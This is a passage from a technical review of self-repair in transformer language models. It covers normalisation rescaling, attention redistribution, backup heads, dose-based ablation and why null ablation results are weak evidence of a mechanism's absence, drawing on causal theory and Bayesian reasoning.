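Here w·r / S is the original score, and w·ΔH / S is the change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, measured with the original divisor. Subtracting the original score gives

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × ΔDE

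The part with ΔDE is the loss we would expect from removing the head, multiplied by a factor close to one. The other part is a gain because it enlarges the existing score. Direct effects are usually much smaller than the whole score, so the gain can matter even when the divisor hardly changes.

Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. Removing the head's contribution lowers the score by 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, and the smaller divisor raises it by 0.02 × 10 = 0.20. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor has offset 38% of the head's direct effect.

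If the ablation shortens the stream by 5%, the repair is complete. The head supplied 5% of the score and the divisor also falls by 5%, so the score stays at exactly 10. Rushing and Nanda found that ablating a last-layer head can shorten the stream by around this much. If the stream shortens by more than 5%, the score rises. When they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the correct token's logit rose on some tokens where the head had been helping.

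The effect also depends on how performance is measured. Rescaling multiplies two tokens' scores by the same factor, so it adds less to the difference between them when that difference is small. In the Mary-and-John task, where the average logit difference is 3.56, a 2% change in the divisor would add only 0.07.

#### Why the stream gets shorter

Removing a vector from a sum shortens the sum most when the vector points the same way as the rest. If a stream has length 10 and a head contributes 0.5 in the same direction, removing the head leaves a length of 9.5. If the head's 0.5 is at right angles to the rest, removing it hardly changes the length. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components point in similar directions, especially when a head strongly predicts the right token, since other components are probably predicting it too. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with a vector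 that is unlikely to point the same way as the stream, so the replacement doesn't make up the lost length.

They measured this for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of a million tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor fell, which helps repair the score, on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

This head was chosen because it shows the effect well, so these percentages are not typical of all heads. Zero ablation also does not always differ much from the other two kinds. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, all three changed the divisor by similar amounts. The same process can occur in Llama models, whose slightly different normalisation step also divides by a measure of the stream's size.

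### How much the normalisation restores

Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimated that the normalisation restores an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. This average depends on their choice to limit each token's fraction to between 0 and 100%.

If the normalisation restores 60% of the loss on one token and makes the loss 40% worse on another, the plain average is 10%, but the average is 30% if negative values are set to zero. Capping values at 100% has the opposite effect, lowering the average when the repair on some tokens exceeds the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda warn that their reported 30% shows that the process exists but does not precisely measure its size.

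They also describe the figure inconsistently, sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect and sometimes as a share of the self-repair. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the network restores 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair, but 30% of the self-repair is only 0.09. Their calculation supports the claim about the direct effect.

Figures in two 2026 papers make the normalisation look less important. Ahmad and colleagues disturbed the signal behind a true-or-false verdict and checked whether normalisation could explain the resulting changes in later neurons. They concluded that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons they checked, which came from three models.

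If only the divisor changed, a neuron's contribution would be multiplied by S/S′. The largest share came from a neuron in Qwen2.5 that contributed −2.86 to the verdict on true statements in the undamaged model. Under the strongest disturbance, S/S′ was 0.89, so rescaling alone would have changed the contribution by (0.89 − 1) × −2.86, or about +0.31. The actual change was +6.94. The neuron also went from opposing the verdict to supporting it, which rescaling cannot cause because the divisor is always positive. In half of the tabulated cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction.

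This does not refute the 30% estimate, because Ahmad and colleagues changed activations instead of deleting them. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, or pushed it further in that direction. Either change puts a new vector into the stream, which can make the stream longer instead of shorter, as it did in the Qwen case. They say that their check does not carry over to deletions, where they accept that the effect is real.

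The other reason is that the two studies measured different things. Rescaling acts on the whole score, but Ahmad and colleagues measured the change in one neuron's contribution. If S/S′ is 1.02, a contribution of −1.42 changes by only about 0.03, while a score of 10 gains 0.2. Rescaling could therefore restore much of a lost score and still explain almost none of the change in any single neuron's contribution.

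*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how normalisation affects ablation results in GPT-2 small. The experimenters recorded the divisors at every normalisation step in the undamaged model, including the steps inside the layers, and reused them after ablating the three name movers. They measured how much more each remaining head mattered after this ablation. With the divisors fixed, the eight documented backups kept about 81% of their increase in importance. The average change for the other heads fell from about zero to clearly negative, so the changing divisors had made heads in general look more important than they were.

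The 81% measures how much more the output changes when the experimenters also remove one of these eight heads. It shows that the backup heads' response is mostly not a product of the normalisation. It leaves out the gain that the rescaling gives to the rest of the score, so it does not follow that the normalisation does the other 19% of the repair.

The closest comparison to the 30% is Gupta and colleagues' breakdown for GPT-2 XL, which leaves 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair, about 14%, for the final normalisation. But that 14% is a share of the repair, not of the direct effect, and it was measured on the logit difference between two names, which gives the rescaling less to enlarge.

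The formula gives no reason to expect repair to make up a fixed percentage of a head's direct effect. For a last-layer head, the repair is (S/S′ − 1) multiplied by the score that remains without the head. The repair is therefore a larger share of the direct effect when the remaining score is high, the direct effect is small or the ablation shortens the stream a lot. Rushing and Nanda's estimate is probably best read as evidence that repair can be substantial when researchers delete single heads and track one token's logit.

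### Redistribution of attention

An attention head can also compensate within its own attention calculation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair.

An attention head computes a score for every position it can attend to. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values at these positions, where a value is the information the head would copy from that position. Because the weights must add up to one, lowering one score raises the weights of all the other positions. If those positions hold similar information, the output hardly changes.

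Suppose a head attends to three positions with attention scores of 2, 2 and 0. The first two positions hold the same information, with a value of 1, and the third has a value of 0. The table shows the weights and the output after removing attention scores.

| Attention scores removed | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 | 0.937 |
| First | 0, 0.881, 0.119 | 0.881 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

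The first position supplies 0.468 of the output, but removing its attention score lowers the output by only 0.056, because the second position takes over most of the first position's weight and supplies the same information. By symmetry, removing only the second attention score has the same small effect. Removing both lowers the output by 0.937, which is more than eight times the sum of the two separate effects.

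If a text contains the same information in more than one place, a later attention head could make up for losing access to one copy by attending more to another. But this repair depends on what the ablation changes. If an experimenter ablates an earlier component that raises the attention scores of both copies, both scores may fall, and neither copy can fully make up for the other.

Methods that use gradients instead of ablation have the same problem. A gradient estimates how much the output would change if one quantity changed slightly. Edin and colleagues show that the gradient for the attention score at position j is

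s_j × sum over all other positions k of s_k × (g_j − g_k)

where s is a position's weight and g is how much the output would rise per unit of extra weight there. If all the positions with substantial weight have the same g, their differences are zero and the gradient almost vanishes. In the example above, the gradient for the first position is 0.468 × 0.063 × (1 − 0), or about 0.03, even though g is 1. A researcher who moved from ablation to ordinary gradients would therefore still underestimate the position's importance, which is why Edin and colleagues developed a corrected gradient method.

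This kind of compensation does not fit neatly into Rushing and Nanda's sum. An earlier component that matters only because it directs a later head's attention has no direct effect to lose, so if softmax redistribution makes up for its removal, the sum does not show the repair.

Edin and colleagues measured how common the process is among the 1% of attention weights that mattered most to the output. They counted a case as self-repair if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. Every input had such cases, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a fact-checking task, removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

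Edin and colleagues selected cases that met the conditions for self-repair, and their counts depend on the thresholds they chose to get a countable set. The results are good evidence that self-repair occurs in real models, but they do not show how much of an average ablation's effect it hides.

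## Whether repair is triggered by damage or always present

Copy suppression and anti-erasure also operate in the undamaged network, and an ablation only gives them less to act on. By contrast, damage seems to trigger a backup head that takes over from a missing name mover. Researchers disagree about which description fits self-repair in general, and how to interpret a null result depends on the answer.

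### Two toy networks with the same null result

McGrath and colleagues illustrated the contrast with a toy model. An early component copies its input u, so its output x equals u. The network's output is

y = x + f

where f is what a later component adds. An experimenter ablates the early component by setting x to 0 and finds that y does not change. McGrath and colleagues gave two rules for f that produce this result.

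Under erasure, the later component's output f is always −x, which cancels the early component's output, so y is 0 both before and after the ablation. Under self-repair, f is 0 while x equals u and becomes u when the ablation sets x to 0, so y equals u both times. Ablating the early component therefore leaves y unchanged in both networks, even though that component had supplied all of y in the self-repair network and none of it in the erasure network.

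The close linear relation that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23 of their Chinchilla model fits both rules. In both toy networks, f rises by exactly u after the ablation, so the compensation is proportional to the early component's contribution. The rules differ only in f before the ablation. By that measure, the Chinchilla model had some of each. Its attention layers contributed more after an ablation, while MLP layers that had been subtracting subtracted less.

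### Dormant parts and natural dropout

*Conditional Co-Ablation* takes the idea of a dormant backup to its limit and proves that ordinary tests cannot find one. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing, and let b be the backup's activation, which is normally 1. Suppose the right answer's score contains the term

q + (1 − q) × b

When the primary set is present, this term is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to b is zero. Without the primary set, the term equals b, so the backup supplies the full amount. In the undamaged model, single ablations and gradients therefore give the same result for this backup as for a component that plays no part.

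The proof shows that such a backup is possible, but not that real networks have one. The eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small are only partly dormant because they contribute a little before any ablation. The size of their output also varies with that of the name movers in the undamaged model. Ranking heads by how closely they did this identified the backups with a score of 0.93, far better than ranking by single ablations.

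The backups' contribution grows gradually as experimenters remove more name movers. This is weaker evidence against a switch than it seems, because eight heads that each switched on abruptly, at different levels of damage, would also produce a total that rises gradually.

If networks contain parts that act only after damage, training must have produced them. One possible explanation is McGrath and colleagues' natural dropout conjecture, that networks learn to tolerate components that break during training. They gave no evidence that such breakages happen, but researchers could look for them in copies of a model saved at different points in training. McGrath and colleagues also mention an alternative explanation, that self-repair is a consequence of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

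Natural dropout explains dormant replacements better than it explains erasure. Erasure makes losing a component less harmful by cancelling most of its effect, but the network then lacks that effect even when the component is intact.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda's idea that a later head does a job left undone is part of a broader view they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer receives a rough version of the final prediction and removes part of the remaining error. Self-repair would then need no special explanation, because an ablation leaves more error for the later layers to remove.

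The best general evidence is that predictions build up over many layers. Researchers who apply the unembedding to the residual stream partway through a model can see the correct token become more likely over successive layers, and a model can remain fairly accurate without its last layer. The name movers and their backups also show that heads in different layers can do the same job.

The evidence from single heads is more mixed. Some heads, called self-repressing, contribute less in response to their own output, and others contribute more. Rushing and Nanda cite both kinds as support for the hypothesis, but only the self-repressing heads fit the idea that a head does less once its effect is present.

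The hypothesis is meant to explain only some components, because there are exceptions such as induction heads and the chain of heads that directs the name movers' attention.

The hypothesis does not need a head that switches on. Suppose the right score is 10, an early layer contributes x, and a later layer always removes half of the remaining error. The later layer then contributes

0.5 × (10 − x) = 5 − 0.5x

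In a simple example, an early layer adds x to a score and a later layer adds 5 − x/2. If x is 6, the later layer adds 2 and the score is 8. If an experimenter ablates the early layer, x becomes 0, the later layer adds 5, and the score is 5. The score falls by 3 instead of 6, although the later layer followed the same rule in both cases.

### An ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues claim that self-repair in general works this way, with later units already opposing the primary set in the undamaged model and an ablation releasing that opposition. They argue that earlier studies could not have shown this, because deleting a component gives only one point of comparison with the normal run. So they varied the strength of the primary set's signal in steps.

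The task was to judge whether a statement is true or false. For each true statement in a collection of facts, they made a false version by swapping in another answer of the same kind. For each of the four models, they kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict as the average score of the words for the right verdict minus the average score of the words for the wrong one.

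The primary set in each model is one or two neurons. Let a be such a neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The experimenters set the activation to

(a + a′)/2 + λ × (a − a′)/2

where λ is the dose. At +1 the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it has the midpoint between the two values, which carries no information about which statement the model is reading. At −1 it has its value from the opposite statement. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false partner, doses of +1, 0 and −1 on the true statement set it to 3, 2 and 1. Doses beyond −1, which Ahmad and colleagues also tried, exaggerate the opposite signal.

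At each dose, they measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict by replacing its activation with its value on the partner statement, where the primary neurons had received the mirror-image dose, and recording how far the verdict fell. The contribution is positive if the unit supported the right verdict and negative if it opposed it. The measure is a total effect, so it includes the unit's influence through components after it.

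### The straight-line law

Between doses of +1 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues found that a later unit's contribution is approximately

contribution = own + γ × λ

The constant, own, is what the unit contributes from information that does not come through the primary neurons, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ measures how strongly the primary signal acts through the unit and is the same for both kinds of statement.

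If a unit's slope γ is negative, its contribution rises as the dose of the primary signal falls, which offsets part of the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. If γ is positive, the contribution falls along with the primary signal, and they call the unit a relay. One counterweight neuron in Qwen2.5 has a constant of about −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. Adding the constant to γ times the dose gives −2.95 at the normal dose of 1 and −0.63 at a dose of −1, close to the measured values of about −2.87 and −0.50. The neuron therefore still opposes the verdict after a full reversal of the signal, but much less strongly.

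"Counterweight" is a broad term because it depends only on the slope. One neuron in Mistral has a constant of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. Averaged over true and false statements, it contributes almost nothing at the normal dose and about +0.19 at a dose of −1. It could be mistaken for a dormant backup, but its response is linear, so whether a unit is silent before damage is a separate question from whether it responds abruptly.

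#### How many units fit

Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units from the model's weights before testing any dose, looking for output vectors that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "wrong" in any language. The units were neurons and finer parts of the output of attention heads and MLP layers. Of the 81 that came after the primary neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Of the 13 without a reliable slope, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

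All 68 units have a detectable slope, but a straight line does not describe all of them well. For two of them, the line explains less than a tenth of the variation when the fit uses a single constant for true and false statements.

The same study tested the law on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed it, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup behaviour Wang and colleagues reported is the release of a coupling that was already present. That is a reasonable interpretation of the seven heads, but it doesn't explain the other three.

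The weights give a separate reason to think the coupling exists before any damage. Ahmad and colleagues compared each primary neuron's output vector with the input weights of the later units, neither of which ablation changes. Better matches tended to go with larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. But the match predicts only the ranking of the slopes, not their signs or exact sizes, and it correlates about as well with a unit's contribution in the undamaged model.

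### How to tell a switch from a line

Suppose a unit's contribution stays at −1 as the dose falls from +1 to 0, then rises steadily to +1 as the dose falls to −1. This unit is a switch in the sense that its contribution doesn't change until the dose is halfway to its opposite value. A proportional unit with the same end points would contribute 0 at dose 0. We can distinguish the two only by measuring at doses between +1 and −1.

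Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to the doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested the predictions at +½ and −½. The predictions missed by a median of 9% of each unit's range. The share of variance explained (R-squared) ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama.

These numbers don't rule out an abrupt response, because the switch in the example would score about as well. A line fitted to its values at +1, 0 and −1 misses its values at the half doses by only 8% of its range. Leaving out the middle dose gives better evidence against an abrupt response. A line fitted to the other four doses would miss the switch's value at 0 by about 38% of its range, whereas Ahmad and colleagues' lines missed the real units' values there by a median of 9%.

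This way of measuring contributions can also hide a threshold. Take the primary neuron that has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Suppose a later neuron is silent whenever the primary activation is 2 or more, and below 2 fires in proportion to the shortfall. At every dose, the measurement compares the two statements with one primary activation as far above 2 as the other is below it. The difference between the later neuron's two activations therefore changes exactly linearly with the dose, and the straight line would not reveal the threshold. This neuron doesn't need damage to trigger it, since it fires on ordinary false statements.

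The line is also only an approximation. At the half doses, a quadratic curve had less than a sixth of the line's misfit, although it changed the estimated slopes by only 0.6 to 2.5%. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test shows a smooth, nearly straight response but does not favour a line over other smooth curves. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 units still follow their lines.

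### Zero, mean and resample ablation as doses

Any replacement value can be converted into a dose. Subtract the midpoint from the replacement value and divide by half the difference between the normal and opposite values:

λ = (replacement − (a + a′)/2) ÷ ((a − a′)/2)

The table shows the result for the neuron with an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The average over the reference set is 2.2.

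| Replacement | New activation | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean ablation | 2.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Resample from a similar false statement | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Resample from a similar true statement | 3 | +1 | −1 |

Neither zero ablation nor resample ablation lets the experimenter choose how much the signal changes. Zero ablation pushes the signal past its opposite value on the true statement and doubles the original signal on the false one. Resample ablation either reverses the signal or leaves it unchanged, depending on which statement the replacement comes from.

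Mean ablation looks the safest here because the average is close to the midpoint, but that depends on the pair. For a pair with activations of 2.9 and 2.7, the midpoint is 2.8 and half the difference is 0.1, so the same average of 2.2 is a dose of −6 on the statement with the higher activation. The dose also depends on the reference set. If three-quarters of its statements are of the same kind as the one under test, the average dose is +0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place. If all of them are, the average dose is +1, and the ablation removes none of the signal on average.

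Ahmad and colleagues argue that these uncontrolled doses help explain why measurements of self-repair vary between studies and between random draws. That is plausible, but they did not rerun the earlier studies at matched doses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives separate evidence that the type of replacement matters. It ranked GPT-2 small's heads by single ablations, and the ranking's score for identifying the backups was 0.603 under zero ablation, 0.691 under resample ablation and 0.753 under mean ablation.

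A dose can be defined only relative to a chosen contrast. A true statement has a natural contrast in a false one, as does a sentence with two names in the same sentence with the names swapped. A random passage of text has no obvious opposite, and the same replacement value would be a different dose under a different contrast. The method is therefore hard to apply to the kind of text on which Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair.

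### What the dose study leaves open

Ahmad and colleagues' study is a 2026 preprint, so other groups have had little time to check it. Except for the test on GPT-2 small, it covers only one task and one answer position, the word that gives the verdict. It is unknown whether the law holds when a model writes longer text.

The choice of units also limits the result. Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose vocabulary effects are easy to read, but compensating units need not be readable in this way. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore applies only to the selected units.

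Their paper also presents the law as the only explanation of self-repair, whereas Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation was unlikely. The law does not cover rescaling by the final normalisation, which Ahmad and colleagues accept occurs when researchers delete components. Nor does it explain why training would produce units that oppose a useful signal.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest that many cases of self-repair may be side effects of putting a network into states that no input could produce. They first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the models, but the effect of the normalisation made them doubt it. Doses between +1 and −1 reduce this worry, because the primary neurons stay between two values that they take on real statements. Those values are still combined with other activations from a different statement, so the state as a whole remains unusual.

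### What each account implies for a null result

If a dormant part takes over after an ablation, the ablated component may have done the whole job in the undamaged network. The null result then reflects how the damaged network behaves. If the component acts directly on the output, its direct effect before the ablation is better evidence of what it did.

Under erasure, the null result correctly shows that the output did not depend on the component. But it does not show that the component was inactive, because a later component was reading its signal and canceling it.

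If iterative inference is right, several components can contribute to a task, and no single one is responsible for it. A null result from ablating one of them mainly shows that the others reduced the error that the ablation left.

On Ahmad and colleagues' account, a null result means little until the researcher knows the dose, because an ablation at a dose close to +1 barely changes the signal. A null result at several known doses would be much stronger evidence that the output does not depend on the signal, because a proportional response has no hidden threshold. Even that would not show that the mechanism is absent, because a backup could make up any shortfall from the primary set in exact proportion. This is the case b = 1 in the formula q + (1 − q) × b, where the score stays the same at every value of q between 0 and 1. The primary set supplies the answer in the undamaged network, but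 ablating it alone gives a null result at every dose.

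## Why a null result from ablation is weak evidence

An ablation tests whether the output would have been different without a component. Philosophers call this the but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, finds it hard to see how the test could be wrong when it picks out a cause, but it misses some causes.

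Mueller (2024) applies this criticism to neural networks in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Most causal methods in interpretability change a component and watch the output, so they miss the same kinds of causes as the but-for test.

### Four networks that give the same null result

Let A be the suspected mechanism and B another component. In each of the four networks below, ablating A leaves the score of some token unchanged.

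The first network lacks the mechanism. Neither A nor B affects the score, which comes from another part of the network.

| Ablated | A's output | B's output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In overdetermination, A and B both supply the answer at the same time, and either one is enough.

| Ablated | A's output | B's output | Score |
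|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In preemption, A supplies the answer and B waits. B supplies it only when A is missing.

| Ablated | A's output | B's output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In cancellation, A raises the score, and B reads A's output and lowers the score by the same amount.

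| Ablated | A's output | B's output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overdetermination and preemption have identical score columns, so no combination of these ablations can distinguish them by score alone. They differ in what B does before A is ablated. Ablating both components reveals overdetermination or preemption, but it does not reveal cancellation, where neither ablating A nor ablating both changes the score. In that case, only ablating B alone shows that A was doing something.

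The toy model y = x + f, from McGrath and colleagues, contains two of these networks. If the input u is 1, their self-repair rule gives the preemption table, with x as A and f as B, and their erasure rule gives the cancellation table. The erasing component only has to read x, but the repairing component also has to read u, because once x is 0 it can't work out what to supply from x alone. A backup therefore needs its own access to the information that the primary component used, which it often has in a transformer through the residual stream.

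Overdetermination also requires a ceiling somewhere between the two components and the measurement. Scores in a transformer are sums, so without one, if A and B each add 1, the total is 2, and ablating A lowers it to 1. Mueller describes a case with a ceiling, where two neurons drive a third whose activation levels off, so either neuron alone brings it close to its maximum.

A ceiling in the measurement can also hide an ablation's effect. Suppose components A and B each add 2 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and everything else adds −1. The undamaged model has a logit difference of 3, and ablating A lowers it to 1. The model still ranks the right answer higher, so an experimenter who records only which answer ranks higher finds no effect. Ablating both A and B lowers the difference to −1, and the model then ranks the wrong answer higher.

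### The same cases in the philosophy of causation

Mueller takes the standard illustration of overdetermination from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so by the but-for test neither rock broke the bottle, which is hard to accept.

If Suzy's rock arrives first, this is a case of preemption. Her rock breaks the bottle and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood, but the bottle would still have shattered without her throw. David Lewis, who gave the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973, held that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about how his theory handled preemption later led him to revise it fairly radically.

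Mueller classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption, and adds that simple ablations would find the primary component and miss only the backup. This is true when the backup compensates only partly. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers together lowered the logit difference a little, so a sensitive enough measurement would detect them. But when the backup takes over completely, ablating the primary component (A in the preemption table) changes nothing, so simple ablations miss it too.

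Another of Hall's examples fits cancellation. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and lives. Survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Mueller uses the example to show that dependence does not always pass along a chain. The example matches the cancellation table if the boulder is A, the ducking is B and the score is the hiker's death, since removing only the ducking kills the hiker.

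Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causes, which McGrath and colleagues suggest as a way to assign responsibility in networks that repair themselves, handles the two kinds of redundancy differently. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) contains the current version. A set of variables is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The variables have their actual values and the outcome occurs.
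2. Changing the variables in the set, while holding some chosen group of other variables at their actual values, prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller set passes the same test.

In the preemption network, removing A while holding B's output at its actual value of 0 drops the score to 0, so A is a cause by itself. In the overdetermination network, removing A alone doesn't change the score, whichever other variables are held at their actual values, because B's actual value is 1. Removing both A and B does change the score, so the pair is the cause and A is part of it. According to the paper, what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. Experimenters also hold other variables at their actual values when they freeze later components during an ablation.

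One difficulty with the definition also applies to ablation, which is that whether something counts as a cause can depend on which alternatives were available. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, she alone is the cause of Bob's death. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane is also part of the cause, even though neither woman acted differently.

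The result of an ablation can also depend on the replacement value. Suppose component A supplies 0.5, component B supplies 1, and the network gives the answer whenever the total is at least 1. Replacing B's output with 0 leaves a total of 0.5, so the network no longer gives the answer. Replacing it with an average value of 0.5 leaves a total of 1, so the ablation gives a null result even though B supplied enough for the answer on its own.

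### Which of these cases occur in real networks

Cancellation is well documented in the MLP neurons that erase earlier outputs and in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. Something close to preemption is also well documented in GPT-2 small's backup heads. These heads already contribute a little before any ablation, so they fall somewhere between the preemption and overdetermination tables.

Strict overdetermination is less certain. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown it in a large language model, because the contributions of components that push towards the same effect usually add up, which makes each one measurable. Makou and colleagues have since used a related idea to explain why circuits that implement the same computation can differ in structure. If a model has redundant pathways, any single connection can be dispensable, and small differences in the inputs determine which connections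 a pruning algorithm keeps.

A greedy algorithm such as ACDC would keep only one of the two mechanisms in the overdetermination network. It ablates A, and because the score doesn't change, it removes A permanently. It then ablates B, and because A is gone, the score collapses, so B stays. The finished circuit reproduces the behaviour with B alone. If the algorithm had tested B first, it would have kept A instead.

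The literature also uses "redundancy" for components that overlap but still show an effect when ablated one at a time. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies Geneformer, a transformer for single-cell data, and reports that ablating two features from the same biological pathway together caused 0.74 times the summed damage from ablating each alone. With three features, the ratio was 0.59. In the overdetermination table, by contrast, the joint effect is large even though the separate effects are zero.

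*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case from animal experiments, in a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. Neurons in both hemispheres show activity that predicts the coming movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Silencing only one side would have suggested that the preparation did not depend on that side, when in fact each hemisphere could maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

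### A dormant backup and an irrelevant part

Checking a component's activation or gradient may not resolve doubts about a null result. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that the perfectly dormant backup described earlier can have the same activation, zero gradient and null ablation effect as a component with no influence on the output at all. Any score that depends only on these three measurements must therefore give the two components the same value.

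A zero gradient thus doesn't independently confirm a null ablation, because the same arrangement causes both. A weaker form of the effect also appears in a real network. On the Mary-and-John task, three gradient-based methods identified the documented backups in GPT-2 small about as poorly as single ablations did, with scores between 0.581 and 0.665, where 0.5 is chance.

The theorem covers only measurements of one component at a time. Comparing the backup heads' outputs with those of the name movers does reveal the backup heads in the undamaged model, but a researcher must already know which components form the primary set to make that comparison.

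### How far a null result should move a belief

A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of scale. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a network has a certain mechanism and that it does not. If the mechanism is absent, the ablation gives a null result 95% of the time, and the other 5% are false alarms. If the mechanism is present and has no backup, the ablation misses it 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the mechanism after a null result is

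(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10

The null result has lowered the researcher's belief from 50% to about 10%, which is strong evidence.

Now suppose that half of such mechanisms have a full backup, and that ablating one of these always gives a null result. The probability of a null result when the mechanism is present becomes 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, and the belief after the null result is

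(0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.37

The same experiment with the same outcome has moved the belief only from 50% to 37%. The result depends heavily on the share of mechanisms with a full backup:

| Share with a full backup | Belief after a null result | Belief after a detected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 95% |
| 10% | 17% | 94% |
| 25% | 25% | 93% |
| 50% | 37% | 90% |

The last column is almost constant. Backups make an ablation effect less likely to appear, but an effect that does appear is nearly as strong evidence for the mechanism as it would be without backups. Backups therefore weaken the evidence from a null result more than the evidence from a positive one.

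Testing more prompts helps little, because it averages out noise but a backup compensates on every prompt. Even if the researcher tested so many prompts that ablation never missed a mechanism without a backup, a null result would leave them 34% confident that the mechanism exists, instead of 37%.

Nobody knows the real share. It probably differs between kinds of mechanism and between models, and the false-alarm and miss rates would differ too. A researcher who reports a null result as strong evidence of absence is implicitly assuming that the share is small.

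### Plainer ways to miss a mechanism

A null result can also be wrong for reasons that do not involve a complete backup. Partial repair makes several of these worse.

After self-repair, the remaining effect of an ablation may be too small to distinguish from numerical noise. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured this noise in three models run in low-precision arithmetic. Repeating 30 neuron interventions per question with a different batch size and without cached computations changed the difference between two answers' logits by as much as 0.125 to 0.5, depending on the model. If a component adds 1 logit and the network restores 70% of that after an ablation, the remaining 0.3 would be indistinguishable from noise in the noisiest model, even though the component's direct contribution is well above the noise. Averaging over many questions reduces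 this noise, but an experiment on a single example cannot do that.

The replacement value may also keep the mechanism working. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, two-option questions about capital cities and selected the 12 neurons whose zero ablation did the most damage. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin between the right and wrong option by 27%. Replacing them with their values from other capital questions changed it by about 0%.

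Resampling gives a null result because these neurons hardly vary between questions. A typical neuron's activation had a magnitude of about 2.5 and differed from its average by only about 0.12. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, and resampling replaces it with nearly the same signal. The null result shows that these neurons don't carry information about Paris in particular, but the model still needs them.

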